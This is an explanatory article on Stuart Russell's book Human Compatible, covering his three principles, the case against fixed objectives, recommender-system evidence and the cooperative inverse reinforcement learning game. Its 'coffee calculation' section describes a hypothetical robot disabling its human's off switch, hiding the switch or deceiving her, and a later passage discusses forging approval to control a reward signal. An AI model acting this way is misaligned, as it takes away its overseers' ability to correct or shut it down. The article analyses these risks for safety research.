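# Stuart Russell's three principles for beneficial machines and the reception of Human Compatible

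## The book, its author and the Berkeley research centre

*Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* is a book by Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Viking published it in the United States on 8 October 2019. It is about how people could keep control of machines that make better decisions than they do. Russell proposes giving up the standard model, his name for building machines to optimise a fixed objective that people supply. He would instead build machines whose only aim is to give people what they want, and which start out unsure what that is. He summarises this proposal in three principles, and researchers at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which he leads, have worked on the mathematics behind them.

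Until then most of the people who worried publicly about superhuman machines stood outside AI research. Russell had co-written its leading textbook.

### Russell's career and change of mind

Russell, born in Portsmouth in 1962, took a physics degree at Oxford and a doctorate in computer science at Stanford, and joined the Berkeley faculty in the mid-1980s. His interest in the subject goes back further. As a schoolboy, Russell recalls in *Human Compatible*, he tried to make a programmable calculator intelligent. It held thirty-six keystrokes, which was not enough, so he got access to a supercomputer at Imperial College London and wrote it a chess program on a stack of punched cards two feet high. (By his own account the program wasn't very good.)

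The textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, written with Peter Norvig, first appeared in 1995. By 2023 more than 1,300 universities in 118 countries were using it. Its last section had the title "What If We Do Succeed?", and in it the two authors allowed for good and bad outcomes without choosing between them. For the third edition, in 2010, they gave more room to the fear of losing control. Russell told the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Human Compatible* (2019) that around 2013 he concluded that the whole field had set up its problem the wrong way. (The institute is a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology.)

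Russell tried out his argument about superintelligent AI in November 2013 on a mostly retired audience at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in south London. He offered five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future: everyone dies, everyone lives forever, people learn to travel faster than light, superior aliens arrive, or people invent superintelligent AI. He chose superintelligent AI because it would help people avoid extinction and, if either was possible, live forever and travel faster than light. In April 2014 he and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek repeated the claim that AI would be the biggest event in human history in a *Huffington Post* piece on the film *Transcendence*. Russell writes that from then on he was publicly committed to the view that his own field might endanger humanity.

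Russell had published his technical worry by the end of that year. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* quotes a comment in which he set aside "spooky emergent consciousness" and named two other problems. The machine's objective may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down, and any sufficiently capable system will tend to secure its own survival and acquire resources. In January 2015 he drafted an open letter asking researchers to make AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more powerful, and he was the first of thousands to sign it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015).

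In an essay for the website Edge, Russell suggested inverse reinforcement learning as one way to align a machine's values with human ones. This method infers what a person is trying to achieve from their behaviour. He had published on it in 1998, and again in 2000 with Andrew Ng.

### The centre at Berkeley

The Center for Human-Compatible AI opened in August 2016 with $5,555,550 over five years from Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker. According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), the grantmaker's staff wanted AI safety to become an established academic field and thought a well-funded centre at a major university would make it easier for researchers to enter. They also wanted to support Russell because they knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who gave as much attention to the risks that concerned them most.

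Spread evenly, the grant came to about $1.1 million a year, less than Russell estimated a fully funded centre could spend, which was $1.5 to $2 million in its first year and roughly $7 million a year later on. He had about $2.1 million from other sources (the Future of Life Institute, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the Leverhulme Trust, whose share ran over ten years), but had already committed most of it or soon would. Open Philanthropy's staff saw a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation. They later renewed the grant, and Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) records a further $11,955,246 over five years, more than twice the first sum.

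Russell's founding colleagues at Berkeley were the computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths. Four more computer scientists joined from Cornell and Michigan. Psychology was relevant to the planned topics, which included how to learn values from text and video, how human inconsistency and limited computing power affect what a machine can infer, and how to trade off one person's values against another's. Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, described the aim as training AI systems to understand what a human really wants, instead of relying on initial programming alone, as engineers had done.

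### What the book contains and whom it addresses

The book has ten chapters in three parts. Chapters 1 to 3 cover intelligence in humans and machines and how AI might progress. Chapters 4 to 6 cover the problems intelligent machines could cause, from deliberate misuse to loss of control, and the debate among researchers over whether to worry. In chapters 7 to 10, Russell makes his proposal and works through its complications, most of which come from human beings (chapter 9 is titled "Complications: Us"). Four appendices give technical background on search, logic, probability and machine learning.

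On the day of publication, Russell told the Future of Life Institute that he had two audiences in mind. He wanted AI researchers to abandon the standard model, and the general public to understand AI as a collection of technologies built within that model, some of them already doing harm. His interviewer, Lucas Perry, suggested a third audience of economists, sociologists and moral philosophers, whose help the problem requires. Russell agreed, saying that those fields have long studied human preferences and motives, and how to act on behalf of more than one person, as a machine serving many people will have to do.

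### Four ideas from decision theory

Russell's examples often feature a person called Harriet and her robot, Robbie. A reader who knows four terms can follow most of what he says about them.

A *reward function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Suppose Harriet sends Robbie out for coffee, and Robbie's reward function gives 10 for hot coffee, 4 for lukewarm coffee and 0 for none. The function assigns no value to the other customers in the queue. Russell bases his case against fixed objectives on omissions like this.

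*Expected value* is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. The near café always has lukewarm coffee, so going there is worth 4. The far café serves hot coffee but is shut half the time, so going there is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Robbie should walk to the far café because its expected value is higher.

The numbers have to measure how much an outcome matters to someone, and money measures that poorly. Russell illustrates this with a choice between a certain $10,000,000 and a 1 percent chance of $1,000,000,100. The gamble's expected payout is one dollar higher, but almost nobody would take it. In the eighteenth century Daniel Bernoulli explained such choices by proposing that people weigh *utility*, the subjective worth of an outcome, which grows more slowly than the sum of money. When Russell asked his graduate students what chance of a billion dollars they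 would accept over a certain ten million, they settled on about 50 percent. Nobody can observe utilities directly, so economists have to infer them from choices like this one, and a robot would have to do the same.

A *prior* is the set of probabilities a reasoner starts with before seeing the evidence, and *updating* means revising those probabilities as evidence comes in. Suppose Robbie starts with a probability of 0.5 that Harriet prefers coffee and 0.5 that she prefers tea. People don't always pick what they like best, so suppose also that a coffee-lover takes coffee nine mornings in ten and a tea-lover takes it two mornings in ten. On Monday Harriet takes coffee. The probability that she prefers coffee rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82, and a second coffee on Tuesday raises it to about 0.95. If the prior had given "prefers tea" a probability of zero, no number of cups of tea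 could have raised it. Russell therefore wants every logically possible preference to start with a probability above zero, however small.

People infer each other's purposes from behaviour all the time, without calculating anything. In *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, a 2020 interview with the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, Russell describes watching someone take money from a cash machine. The purpose seems obvious until the person steps back and does it all again. The onlooker then notices a film camera, which suggests that the person is acting.

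*Superintelligence* means intelligence beyond that of humans in almost every domain. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, was not superintelligent because it could only play Go. A superintelligent Robbie would make better decisions than Harriet about a Go position, her mortgage or the design of a vaccine. In 2019 Russell thought that building such machines would take several more breakthroughs and was quite unlikely within a few years, but that it was prudent to prepare for them.

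### The three principles

The first principle reads: "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." *Preferences* here covers everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future, so Harriet's preferences include her grandchildren's lives as well as her coffee.

The second principle is that the machine "is initially uncertain about what those preferences are." A machine that is uncertain about its objective has a reason to ask permission and accept correction, so Russell does not regard the uncertainty as a defect for engineers to remove as fast as they can. The formal model of the principles is largely an attempt to make that reason precise.

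The third principle is that "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior." Behaviour includes any choice between options, speech, an irritated refusal to answer a question, and everything people have ever written or filmed.

Russell's three principles invite comparison with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the commands built into the robots of his stories. But Russell's principles are meant to guide the people who design machines, not to be typed in as code. King (2020), reporting on a lecture at the University of California, San Diego, says he called them "informal" principles, which designers then use in development. Russell distrusts hardwired rules. At the TED conference in 2017, he was asked whether it would be enough to hardwire one law, that a machine must always obey a human who reaches for the off switch. He said that would be a terrible idea,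 because a five-year-old riding alone in a self-driving car should not be able to shut it down on the road.

Asimov's third law requires a robot to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two laws. Russell has no such principle. He told 80,000 Hours that the only good reason for a machine to keep itself in working order is that people benefit from it, and that his first principle already covers this.

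Russell had published a version of the principles in June 2016, three years before the book, in a Scientific American essay, *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* The wording differs only slightly, but the differences matter for later disputes. In the essay, the machine was to serve human "values", a word that can suggest moral ideals. In his TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) had to explain that he meant nothing "goody-goody", only whatever people would prefer their lives to be like, and by 2019 he was using the word "preferences". The essay also included the possibility that the machine might never become completely certain about human values. The book's second principle mentions only initial uncertainty, which leaves open how much doubt remains after the machine has watched people for a long time. The book also makes a stronger claim about behaviour, calling it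 the ultimate source of information about human preferences, while the essay required only that a machine be able to learn from human choices.

*Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2017), a set of conference slides from January of that year, presented the idea as joint work with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli, Dragan, Abbeel and Griffiths. In a Stanford talk that March, also called *Provably beneficial AI* (2017), Russell asked for a "fundamental reorientation of the field". In his TED talk in April, he labelled the first two principles "altruism" and "humility".

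The book's three principles reappear word for word in Russell's later paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. In 2021 he gave the Reith Lectures, the BBC's annual series of radio talks by a prominent thinker. He was the first computer scientist the BBC had chosen, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell: The Biggest Event in Human History* (2021). The first of his four lectures took its title from the line he had tried out in Dulwich, and the others dealt with warfare, the economy and the human future.

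In March 2023 Russell signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Human Compatible has been Reissued in the UK in 2023* (2023) announced a British reissue of the book, published on 28 September. The reissue reprints the 2019 text with a new cover and an afterword of about 25 pages on developments since the first edition.

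## Russell's case against machines with fixed objectives

Russell's proposal is needed only if engineers cannot write down what people want and leave a machine to pursue it. His argument that they cannot starts from a method AI shares with several other disciplines, in which someone chooses a quantity and then finds the actions that maximise or minimise it. Russell (2022) points out in *If We Succeed* that control theorists minimise a cost, statisticians minimise an expected loss, operations researchers maximise a reward, and economists maximise the utility of individuals or the welfare of groups. AI researchers adopted the same method when they defined a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. That definition is the core of the standard model, and it places no condition on what the objectives are.

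Russell traces the idea of fixed objectives to Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means, not ends. He thinks this is a perfectly reasonable account of human intelligence, because a person's objectives are their own. But a machine gets its objectives from someone else, who may have left something out. This hardly matters in chess or Go, where the rules define winning completely, but it matters a great deal in choosing a medical treatment, because the patient, the family, the doctors, the insurer and the taxpayer all have preferences, and nobody knows them all at the start.

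### Objectives that leave something out

King Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and his food and his daughter turned to gold too. Russell calls this kind of failure the King Midas problem, and notes that people in stories about genies tend to use their third wish to undo the first two. He thinks more careful drafting would not solve the problem because, as Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports, nobody can list every goal, exception and caveat and weight them all correctly, or even know what the right ones are.

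Economists use the word externality for damage to things that an objective leaves out. Russell used it in a Facebook argument with other AI researchers in September 2019, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. His example was the fossil-fuel company, which maximises profit. He said it began planning for global warming five decades ago and outwitted the rest of the human race. Governments can measure pollution and tax it, but damage to what people believe or want is much harder to price.

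An omission from a machine's objective may do little harm while the machine is weak. Suppose Harriet's instructions reward Robbie only for bringing coffee quickly. A clumsy Robbie walks along the pavement and waits his turn. A better planner cuts across the neighbour's seedlings, and an even better one sets off the café's fire alarm to clear the queue. The objective is the same in all three cases, but a more capable Robbie finds more ways to exploit the omission. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, made a similar point about companies and the law in the Facebook thread. He wrote that smarter agents find it easier to exploit the gap between the rules and the common good, and that as they gain power, mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react.

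### The coffee calculation

The obvious remedy, switching Robbie off when he misbehaves, may fail because he can't achieve his objective once he is off, which gives him a reason to resist. Russell makes this point in his best-known line, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

Suppose fetching the coffee is worth 1 to Robbie and nothing else has any value. There is a 0.01 probability that Harriet will switch him off on the way, in which case he scores 0. He also has a button that disables Harriet, and pressing it does not lower his score. If he leaves her alone, his expected value is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99. If he presses the button, it is 1. A machine that maximises expected value will press the button, and would do so even if the chance of a switch-off were one in a million. Robbie would do this without any survival instinct or dislike of Harriet, because staying switched on is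 an instrumental goal, worth having for the sake of the coffee.

Robbie's choice depends on the probability *p* that Harriet switches him off and the amount *c* that his objective deducts for disabling her. Pressing the button is worth 1 − *c* and not pressing it is worth 1 − *p*, so he presses it whenever *c* is less than *p*. A designer who thinks of this case can therefore fix it. With a deduction of 0.05, pressing the button is worth only 0.95, and Robbie leaves Harriet alone if *p* is below 0.05. Yann LeCun, who had directed Facebook's AI research, thought any competent designer would add such terms. Russell replied that there was "no hope" of working out the right objective in advance and putting it into the machine. The deduction covers only one action. Robbie might also hide the switch, lock the door behind him or persuade Harriet that the switch is broken, and his objective deducts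 nothing for any of these until someone thinks to add a term for it.

I find the arithmetic hard to dispute, but it covers less than Russell sometimes claims for it.

The argument identifies the best plan for a machine that really does search for the best plan, in a world that contains the button. It does not show whether the machines people build will behave that way. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad separates two claims that Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, had treated as one: that certain things are useful for a wide range of goals, and that intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Russell's statement that the standard model makes a loss of control "almost inevitable" depends on both claims.

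### The gorilla problem

Russell's gorilla problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than themselves. The name refers to gorillas, whose habitat and survival now depend on the whims of a more intelligent species. Alan Turing gave a gloomy answer in a 1951 lecture, saying that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

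Rohin Shah, then a researcher at Russell's centre, notes a weakness in the comparison in his summary of the book: gorillas had no say in the design of humans, whereas people will design the machines. That helps only if the design is good, and Shah concludes that people should have sound arguments for why theirs will avoid the problem. Russell sees no such argument for the standard model, in which designers give a machine an objective with gaps in it and then make the machine better at pursuing it.

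### Do social-media feeds change their users?

Russell says this is already happening on social media. The algorithms that choose what people see typically maximise clicks or some other measure of engagement. In *Human Compatible* he argues that changing people's preferences "so that they become more predictable" achieves this better than showing them what they already like, and that people with extreme political views are more predictable in what they click on. The consequences he lists include the resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO.

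*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-wrote, demonstrated the incentive in simulation, using artificial users whose tastes drifted according to what they saw. A recommender trained to maximise long-run engagement made their tastes converge. A recommender that looked only at the next click did the same to a lesser degree, so drift can occur without long-range planning. On the paper's measure of unwanted influence, the long-range recommender did 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40% worse than one penalised for shifting tastes. Carroll and colleagues conceded that the extent of such manipulation in practice "has yet to be measured".

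A simpler explanation for extreme content in feeds is that it gets clicks in the short term. A commenter in the forum discussion *Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?* guessed that, for this reason, training would favour the same algorithm even if extreme posts did nothing to make people predictable. The little evidence on predictability doesn't favour Russell. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), a study of TikTok, found that users' topics of interest changed frequently and never settled. The researchers' model could predict whether someone would watch more than a tenth of a video with only 70% accuracy. TikTok has far more data than they did, though, and they did not test whether the feed had made anyone easier to predict.

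There is much better evidence that engagement is a poor objective. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm picked for each of 806 users with the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The algorithm favoured angry, partisan tweets hostile to the other side, and users did not prefer the political tweets it chose. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 users of X (formerly Twitter) about their values. These correlated positively (0.30) with the values expressed by the accounts they followed, and negatively (−0.15) with those the algorithm promoted. One possible cause is that people reply to posts they object to, and X's algorithm weights a predicted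 reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Nobody has yet tested whether this causes the mismatch. If it does, the feed is an example of the King Midas problem. But if the algorithm had also changed users' values to fit what it promotes, the two would presumably match better than this.

In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users of X to spend seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed. They report in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) that people who moved onto the algorithmic feed shifted to the right. These users were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Moving people off the algorithmic feed had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led newcomers to follow conservative activists, and users kept following such accounts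 after the algorithm was switched off. An experiment that only switches a feed off can therefore miss what the feed did earlier. This is a reason for caution about the large experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election, which suggested that feeds don't change people's politics. Researchers in those experiments restored chronological order, removed reshared posts or showed fewer like-minded sources, and detected no change in polarisation from any of these.

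This influence was real and lasting, but it shifted people in only one political direction, and neither switch affected hostility between the parties. Russell's mechanism, by contrast, should push people on both sides towards their own extreme.

Other experiments have changed the ranking itself. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found in controlled experiments that personalisation combined with a reward for engagement increased both polarisation and the consumption of extreme content. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile political posts up or down people's real X feeds for about a week. This changed people's ratings by roughly 2 degrees on a 100-point scale of warmth towards each party.

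The longest test came from Russell's centre. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, across Facebook, Reddit and X, for six months around the 2024 election. The alternatives favoured content such as constructive posts and reliable news. Together they reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees, which would undo about two and a half years of the average increase in the United States. The researchers could alter feeds only on desktop computers, and they expect a bigger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed. They found no significant effect on support for partisan violence.

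Their figures for time spent pose a different problem for Russell. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit under the new rankings, but 0.32 minutes a day more on X. If outsiders can increase use by making a feed less divisive, X's algorithm can't have been maximising time spent very well, let alone have learned to reshape its users for that purpose.

Russell was right that platforms gave powerful systems a bad objective and that feeds can shift opinions. No experiment has shown that feeds do this by making people more predictable, and the measured effects are far too small to support the claim that they could bring down NATO. His general argument doesn't need these stronger claims. When LeCun remarked in the Facebook thread that the company had stopped maximising clicks years earlier, Russell replied that it had stopped because the objective was wrong, as he had been arguing.

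### Answers to those who dismiss the risk

In chapter 6 of the book, "The Not-So-Great Debate", Russell replies to the sceptics. He condensed the chapter into a magazine article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He barely answers some arguments, such as the one that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. He spends a page or two on others, usually building his reply around an analogy.

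Andrew Ng, Russell's co-author on inverse reinforcement learning, had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". Russell answers that when to start depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the danger will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on the problem. He adds that a closer analogy than Ng's would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe there. This reply is one of his strongest, and it holds even if superintelligence is decades away. The asteroid comparison slightly favors his case, because astronomers would know what they had to deflect, while early work on AI might prepare for the wrong kind of machine. Shah, who agreed with much of the book, thought powerful systems might come from learning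 alone, without the conceptual breakthroughs Russell expected, and bring problems the book doesn't cover.

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell points to chimpanzees, which probably have better short-term memory than people. By Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, but that doesn't protect chimpanzees from humans. The reply is strong because it works even if Kelly's premise is true. Russell accepts that premise. He wrote in 2022 that a single scale of intelligence is "completely inapplicable" to machines and that there will be no one moment when AI overtakes people. He doesn't say which abilities, in what combination, would put humans in the chimpanzees' position.

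He is hastier with the AI100 report, a long-range study of the field by AI researchers, which said that "no race of superhuman robots" was on the horizon "or probably even possible". Russell compares this to cancer biologists announcing they had always known there would never be a cure. He reasonably asks what evidence could show that no physical arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. But he treats a remark about a race of robots as a claim that even human-level AI is impossible, ignores the word "probably", and attributes the statement to tribalism, which is a guess about motives.

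Some people say "we can always just switch it off". Russell replies that a superintelligent machine will have thought of that, and that people can no more do it than they can beat AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares. This holds for a machine that already outplans its owners and has some means of stopping them, but it doesn't address the weaker machines that come first, which people could switch off and learn from. Russell gave a better answer in the Facebook thread, where he said that nobody can switch off Facebook's platform because it is part of a corporation built to maximise profit. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* similarly suggests that once everyone uses AI systems for everything, keeping them in a sealed box is no more plausible than boxing in electricity.

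The psychologist Steven Pinker trusted the "culture of safety in advanced societies" to deal with any serious risk. Russell mentions Chernobyl and Fukushima, then observes that a culture of safety, where it works, consists of people pointing out how things could fail. This seems hard to answer. Russell is equally effective against the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the trouble it was causing. Russell replies that the program may understand the trouble perfectly well but has no reason to stop if its objective leaves that trouble out.

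## The three principles as a mathematical game

One plan for building a machine on Russell's principles is to use inverse reinforcement learning alone. Robbie the robot would watch Harriet, infer the reward function that explains what she does, and act on it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) identifies two flaws in this plan. One is that a robot that adopts Harriet's reward function will see her drink coffee every morning and end up trying to get coffee for itself. Engineers can easily fix this by rewarding Robbie when Harriet gets her coffee.

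The other flaw, which is harder to fix, is that the method assumes Harriet behaves as she would if Robbie weren't there. But someone who wants a robot to learn will explain the steps, show it where she keeps the spare coffee, and warn it about leaving the pot on the hotplate. This is an inefficient way to make one cup, so a robot that assumes efficiency will misread it. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors therefore put the person and the robot into a single game and scored both by the person's preferences.

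### The parts of an assistance game

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" includes a small example about making office supplies, which Russell retells in *Human Compatible*. Harriet makes a couple of items by hand while Robbie watches, and then Robbie makes a large batch. Harriet values a paperclip at *v* and a staple at 1 − *v*, and only she knows *v*. The table lists each part of the general definition with its equivalent in this example.

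| Part of the game | Symbol | In the paperclip game |
|---|---|---|
| States of the world | *S* | How many paperclips and staples Harriet owns, and whose turn it is |
| Harriet's actions | *A*ᴴ | Make two paperclips, one of each, or two staples |
| Robbie's actions | *A*ᴿ | Make 90 paperclips, 50 of each, or 90 staples |
| Transitions: the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | *T* | The new items join the stock, with no element of chance |
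| Hidden reward parameter | θ, from a set Θ | *v*, a number from 0 to 1 |
| Shared reward function | *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ) | *v* for each new paperclip plus 1 − *v* for each new staple |
| Starting probabilities | *P*₀ | No stock, and every value of *v* equally likely |
| Discount factor: how much each step's delay shrinks a reward | γ, from 0 to 1 | 1, so delay costs nothing |

The game begins with a random draw of a starting state and a value of θ. Only Harriet sees θ, but both players know the probabilities it was drawn from. At each step, both players observe the state, choose their actions, see each other's actions and receive the same reward. A *policy* is a complete plan for choosing actions. Harriet's may depend on θ and on everything that has happened so far, while Robbie's may depend only on the states and actions he has seen. The best pair of policies has the highest expected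 total reward, with later rewards discounted by γ.

Robbie is therefore trying to maximize a reward he cannot observe. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward arrives as a signal, and a clever enough machine could take control of the signal's source and reward itself without doing the task. In his January 2017 slides, Russell called this a mistake in the mathematical framework. He argued that a reward signal is a human action that carries information about the true reward. If Robbie forged Harriet's approval, he would lose a source of evidence about what she values without making her any better off.

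Rohin Shah's summary of the book matches each principle to a part of the game. The first principle, that the machine's only aim is to realise human preferences, corresponds to the shared reward function. Because that function describes a world containing both players, it can assign reward for Harriet having coffee but not for Robbie having it. The second principle, that the machine is initially uncertain about those preferences, corresponds to the rule that only Harriet sees θ. The third, that human behaviour is the source of evidence about them, applies when Robbie watches Harriet act and assumes that she knows he can't see θ and chooses her actions to serve it.

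That assumption is not among the rules of the game. The rules let Harriet follow any policy at all, and what Robbie can learn from an action depends on which policy he thinks she is following. His belief *b*(θ) starts as his prior, and he updates it after each action *a* as he did when Harriet took coffee:

*b*(θ after *a*) ∝ *b*(θ) × P(*a* given θ)

The last term is the probability that someone with that θ would do *a*, and ∝ means that Robbie rescales the results to add up to one. If people choose differently from how he assumes, the last term is wrong, and he will draw the wrong conclusions about θ even from accurate observations.

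*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* compares the game to what economists call a principal–agent problem, in which an employer has to give an employee a reason to serve the employer's interests. Unlike the employee, the robot by definition has no interests of its own, so everything that goes wrong between Harriet and Robbie comes from what he doesn't know. The game assumes that engineers can build a machine whose only aim is to serve Harriet's interests, but the mathematics doesn't include a method for doing so.

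The game also assumes that Harriet knows θ from the start and that it never changes. Hadfield-Menell discussed this in a podcast interview with Filan (2021), another student of Russell's. If θ stands for what would be good for Harriet overall, it may well be constant, but it's doubtful that she knows it. She does know how she feels from day to day, but if θ stands for that, it changes. So it is hard to find a reading of θ on which both assumptions are true. Hadfield-Menell and others later studied a version in which the person has to find out what she likes by trying things, as someone from a society without tea or coffee would have to.

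### How two players become one planner

Finding the best pair of policies looks very hard, because Harriet's best action depends on how Robbie will interpret it, and his interpretation depends on how she chooses her actions. When several players each have private information, the running time of the known general methods grows doubly exponentially (as an exponential of an exponential) with the size of the problem.

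In an assistance game, θ is the only private information, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to simplify the problem. They introduced an imaginary coordinator who can see the state and everybody's actions but not θ. Before each step, the coordinator gives Robbie an action and gives Harriet a rule to apply to her own *v*, such as "if *v* is above 0.6 make two paperclips, otherwise make two staples". This turns the two-player game into a problem for one planner who cannot see the whole situation, called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which researchers have standard methods for solving. The paper's first theorem is that the coordinator can do exactly as well as any pair of policies in the original game, and that the number of hidden situations to track is only the number of states times the number of possible θs, or 110 with 10 states and 11 possible values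 of *v*.

At least one best pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and Robbie's belief. Once he has updated his belief on what Harriet did, he doesn't need to remember it.

The simplified problem can still be very large. If Harriet has three actions and *v* has 11 possible values, the coordinator has 3¹¹, or 177,147, rules to choose from at every step. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors acknowledged this. Russell's popular account does not discuss computation in the paperclip game, which can be solved with a few lines of arithmetic.

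### The paperclip game worked through

Suppose first that Harriet ignores Robbie. Two paperclips are worth 2*v* to her, two staples are worth 2(1 − *v*), and one of each is always worth 1. She makes two paperclips if *v* is above 0.5 and two staples if it is below. She has no reason to make one of each unless *v* is 0.5.

Robbie sees two paperclips and concludes that *v* lies somewhere between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75. According to the paper's second theorem, his best policy when he will learn nothing more is to act as though the average of his belief were the true value. Ninety paperclips are then worth 90 × 0.75 = 67.5, compared with 50 for 50 of each and 22.5 for 90 staples, so he makes 90 paperclips. If he sees two staples, he makes 90 staples by the same reasoning. If he sees one of each, he takes *v* to be 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

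Harriet now takes Robbie's reaction into account. If she makes two paperclips, the pair will produce 92 paperclips, worth 92*v*. If she makes one of each, they will produce 51 of each, worth 51. She should therefore make two paperclips only if *v* is above 51/92, about 0.554, and two staples only if it is below 41/92, about 0.446. In between, she should make one of each. At *v* = 0.52, for example, she gives up 0.04 on her own items, because one of each is worth 1 and two paperclips are worth 1.04. But Robbie's batch is now worth 50 to her instead of 46.8. Robbie's best replies to her new policy are the same as before, so neither has any reason to change. This is an *equilibrium*, and it proves the paper's third theorem, that in some games Harriet does better if she stops behaving as an expert would alone.

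The figures in the book are correct, and averaging over all values of *v* gives a sense of how much each kind of cooperation is worth. If Robbie pays no attention to Harriet, he makes 50 of each and the two of them average 51.5. If she acts as though alone and he learns from watching, the average is 69.0. If she teaches, it is 69.3. So in this game nearly all the benefit comes from watching, and teaching adds about 0.4 percent. It helps only when *v* is in the middle band, which happens 11 percent of the time, and then it is worth 2.5 on average. (Russell says in a note that he chose the numbers just to make the game interesting.)

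With teaching, Harriet and Robbie average 69.272, almost the 69.278 they would average if Robbie knew *v* exactly. Russell writes that Robbie "acts just as he would if he did know her preferences exactly", which is very nearly true. If Robbie knew *v*, he would switch to 90 paperclips at 5/9, slightly above Harriet's threshold of 51/92. When *v* falls between these two values, or in the matching range for staples, Robbie, relying on her teaching, makes the wrong batch. This happens in about one game in 414 and lowers the result by at most 0.11.

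Robbie never learns the exact value of *v*, only which of three ranges it lies in. He needs little more than that, since he has only three batches to choose from. Hadfield-Menell considered this a merit of the approach. Nobody has to tell the robot whether its task is narrow or broad, because it learns about whatever would affect its actions.

An awkward consequence of the second theorem is that Robbie, on his only turn, adopts the average of his belief as his objective and maximises it, exactly as a machine in the standard model would. Russell acknowledged in *If We Succeed* that uncertainty about the true objective makes a difference only when more evidence about it may arrive, and otherwise averages out into a fixed objective. Robbie's humility therefore depends on his having something left to learn from Harriet, and this greatly affects whether he will let her switch him off.

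### Teaching a robot on a grid

The paper's experiments tested teaching in a more complicated setting, with a simulated robot moving around a grid. The grid had 3 or 10 landmarks. Both players knew where these were, but only Harriet knew how good or bad each one was, on a scale from −1 to 1. Harriet steered for the first half of the time while Robbie watched. The robot then moved to a random square, and Robbie took the controls.

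A program played Harriet in two ways. As an expert, it steered so as to collect as much reward as possible, as if nobody were learning from it. As a teacher, it chose the path τ that maximised

φ(τ) · θ − η ‖φ(θ) − φ(τ)‖²

φ(τ) records how much time the path spends near each landmark, so the first term is the reward Harriet collects. φ(θ) is the record Robbie would expect, on average, from someone with her preferences, so the second term penalises paths that would mislead him. The weight η, which the researchers tuned beforehand, sets how much reward she will give up to make her preferences clear.

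In the example from Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors, the expert goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so Robbie learns little beyond its location. The teacher visits both good areas, which gives Robbie a much better map.

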